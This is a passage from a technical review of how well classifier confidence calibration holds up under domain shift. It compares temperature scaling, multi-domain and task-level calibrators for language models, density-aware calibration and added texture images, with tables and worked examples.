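| PACS, photographs and drawings | 9.8 | 3.6 | 12% | 10% | 17% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home | 10.5 | 3.1 | 9% | 60% | 9% | 2% | 77% |
| Digits | 12.6 | 4.7 | 19% | 67% | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 16.9 | 8.7 | 36% | 22% | 39% | 47% | 49% |

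The multi-domain rules hardly improved on source scaling here, probably because Choi and colleagues trained the network on the same three domains they used for calibration. Held-out images from a training domain are a poor guide to how far accuracy falls on a new one. When they trained on one PACS domain and calibrated on two others, as Gong and colleagues had done, the gap between consistency and the ensemble of cluster rules nearly closed, with errors of 12.1% and 13.0%. A user with several labelled domains should therefore keep some of them out of training, although this can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 78% to 50% in this experiment.

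The consistency and noise methods both fail on easy targets. With photographs as the PACS target, the ECE was only 1.3% before calibration, but the consistency method raised it to 8.6% and the noise method to 15.7%. Both methods raise the temperature whether or not the target needs it.

Separating style from content may not be essential. A simpler loss that compares the predictions for two images of the same class gave an error of 6.3% on PACS and 5.3% on Office-Home, compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for the full method. Any added term that raises the temperature may provide much of the benefit.

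### Language models on new tasks

Users often give language models new tasks, and a temperature fitted on one task is frequently wrong for another. In *BaseCal*, when a temperature was fitted on one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was on average 8.9 points higher on other sets than on the set used for fitting. The version of BaseCal that converts the model's internal features was much more stable, though it was also trained on only one set.

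In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) apply the multi-domain idea to tasks. Their calibrator, a small network $\psi$, predicts a task's temperature from its questions.

1. Collect labelled questions from many tasks, and record the language model's internal features $\phi(x)$ for each question.
2. For each task, average the outputs of $\psi$ over its $N$ questions:

$$\tau=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n))$$

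3. Train $\psi$ so that these temperatures give a low log-loss on the tasks' labelled answers, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1.
4. For a new task, compute $\tau$ from its unlabelled questions and divide the logits by it.

The calibrator is finished before the new task appears, but step 4 still needs a sample of the task's questions. The final training formula subtracts the term for the preferred temperatures, while the derivation adds it. A reimplementation that subtracts the term would push the temperatures away from 1.

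Shen and colleagues report that their method calibrates better than competing methods across several benchmarks and adds only about 0.5% to the time taken to answer. A calibrator trained for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. One temperature per task worked better than one per question, possibly because averaging removes noise from individual predictions. They claim transfer only to new tasks similar to the training tasks.

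*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) extends this to new combinations of model and task. The language model classifies a series of inputs, and the calibrator adjusts each confidence based on which earlier predictions were correct. Training ignores the first five predictions, so the calibrator must use this record instead of memorising how hard each training task is. The method needs a few target labels to check the earlier predictions.

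The same work proposes a test for whether the calibrator should transfer. The test describes each model–task pair by its average confidence and accuracy at every position in the series, and checks whether new pairs fall among the training pairs. The condition is sensible, but measuring accuracy requires labels, so a user without labels cannot check it in advance.

Another option is to train the language model itself to give better confidences. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards. On GPQA and TriviaQA, two question sets unlike the training data, the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models both had a lower ECE than when trained with the best single-confidence method.

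### A temperature based on distance

A network has little experience of inputs that lie far from all its training data, so its confidence there deserves less trust. Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, introduced, turns this into a separate temperature for each input:

1. Run the input $x$ through the network and record its features at several layers.
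2. At each layer $l$, find the distance $s_l$ to the $k$-th nearest training example. They used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10.
3. Divide the logits by

$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l,\qquad w_l\ge 0$$

4. If desired, apply an ordinary calibrator, such as temperature scaling, to the result.

The weights $w_l$ minimise the squared error of the probabilities on held-out source data. They cannot be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature.

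Suppose $w_0=1$ and a single layer has weight 2. With a logit margin of 4 between two classes, an input at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.92, while an input at distance 0.8 gets a temperature of 2.6 and a confidence of 0.82. In the easy/hard example, the right temperature is 1.36 for easy inputs and 9.87 for hard ones. If hard inputs were further from the training data, this method could learn both temperatures, and they would remain correct for any mix of easy and hard inputs in the target domain.

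The method should transfer if accuracy varies with distance outside the source domain as it does within it. It can fail if the source contains few distant inputs to learn from, or if the network maps unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones.

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues tested 12 networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The average ECE was 18.1% before calibration, 7.3% with source scaling and 6.1% when they added distances. Adding distances lowered the error for every network, though often only slightly, and most of the average reduction came from source scaling. They found that the final logits were never among the most useful layers, which suggests that earlier layers contain information that ordinary calibrators miss.

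### A comparison on natural shifts

Most of the evidence for noise and distance comes from artificial corruptions, which may not represent real changes of domain. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested calibrators on eight tasks with natural shifts:

| Data | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, photographs | Subgroups within each class | 17 |
| Entity30, photographs | Subgroups within each class | 30 |
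| iCam, wildlife photographs | Location, class frequencies | 182 |
| DomainNet, photographs to other styles | Image style, class frequencies | 345 |
| CameLyon, tissue slides | Staining | 2 |
| Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, disease prevalence | 2 |
| Retina images | Equipment, patients, disease prevalence | 5 |
| EMBED, mammograms | Scanner | 4 |

Their 420 models include six architectures trained from scratch and several fine-tuned from large pretrained models. They trained these with ordinary log-loss and four alternatives meant to prevent overconfidence. For calibration after training, they compared temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and energy-based calibration, which sets a temperature for each input from the overall size of its logits. They also added density-aware calibration to several of these methods. They evaluated the results with the ECE and the Brier score.

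Energy-based calibration was designed for shifted data, and its fit includes images unrelated to the task. To make the comparison fair, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other calibrators the same images. For temperature scaling, they

1. took photographs of textures, equal in number to about 10% of the calibration set;
2. labelled each one with equal probability $1/K$ for all $K$ classes;
3. fitted the temperature on the source and texture images together.

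The same texture photographs served for every task, including the mammograms.

With these unrelated texture images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well on shifted data as energy-based calibration, and it was the most consistent method across the eight tasks. Calibrators that used the textures differed significantly from those that did not, but not from each other, so using the textures mattered more than the choice of calibrator. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on the mammograms, changed little on Living17, Entity30 and the chest X-rays, and made some calibrators worse on the tissue slides.

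The derivative used to explain PseudoCal shows why texture photographs can help with mammograms. For an image with equal label probabilities, it becomes

$$\sum_k p_k(T)\,z_k-\frac1K\sum_k z_k$$

This is positive unless all the logits are equal, so every added image raises the temperature. The effect is larger when the network is confident about textures, so it partly reflects how overconfident the network is on unfamiliar inputs, but it contains no information about the target.

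In the easy/hard example, suppose the classifier also has a margin of 4 on the textures. Adding 100 textures to the 1,000 labeled source examples raises the temperature from 1.68 to 2.03 and lowers the confidence from 0.915 to 0.877. The target ECE falls from 17.5% to 13.7%, while the source ECE rises from zero to 3.8%. Reaching the correct confidence of 0.74 would take about 730 textures, but finding that number requires target labels. Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% because it was a good compromise between source and shifted data on most tasks, though the best amount varied.

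In the experiments, the trade-off between performance on shifted data and on original data was especially clear for calibrators with added images, so a user who expects mostly data like the original may do better without the added images.

The training method made little difference when a calibrator was applied afterward. Without a calibrator, models trained from scratch did best with a combination of label smoothing, which softens the training labels, and a penalty on overly certain predictions. This combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of ordinary training.

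The advice on added images reverses for ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three randomly chosen models and found that this improved calibration whichever calibrator they used. Adding textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration on shifted data, and even more so on the original data. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence wherever the models disagree. If two models give a class probability 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63. Raising each model's temperature as well can leave the ensemble underconfident.

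Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model in an ensemble before averaging gave the best results under shift. Scaling after averaging was usually better on the original domain. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, with each member scaled first, had the best calibration overall.

The study has no oracle, so the share of an oracle's improvement that each method recovers cannot be calculated. It also does not compare temperature scaling with added images to CPCS and TransCal, which require target inputs, or to the noise-based and multi-domain methods.
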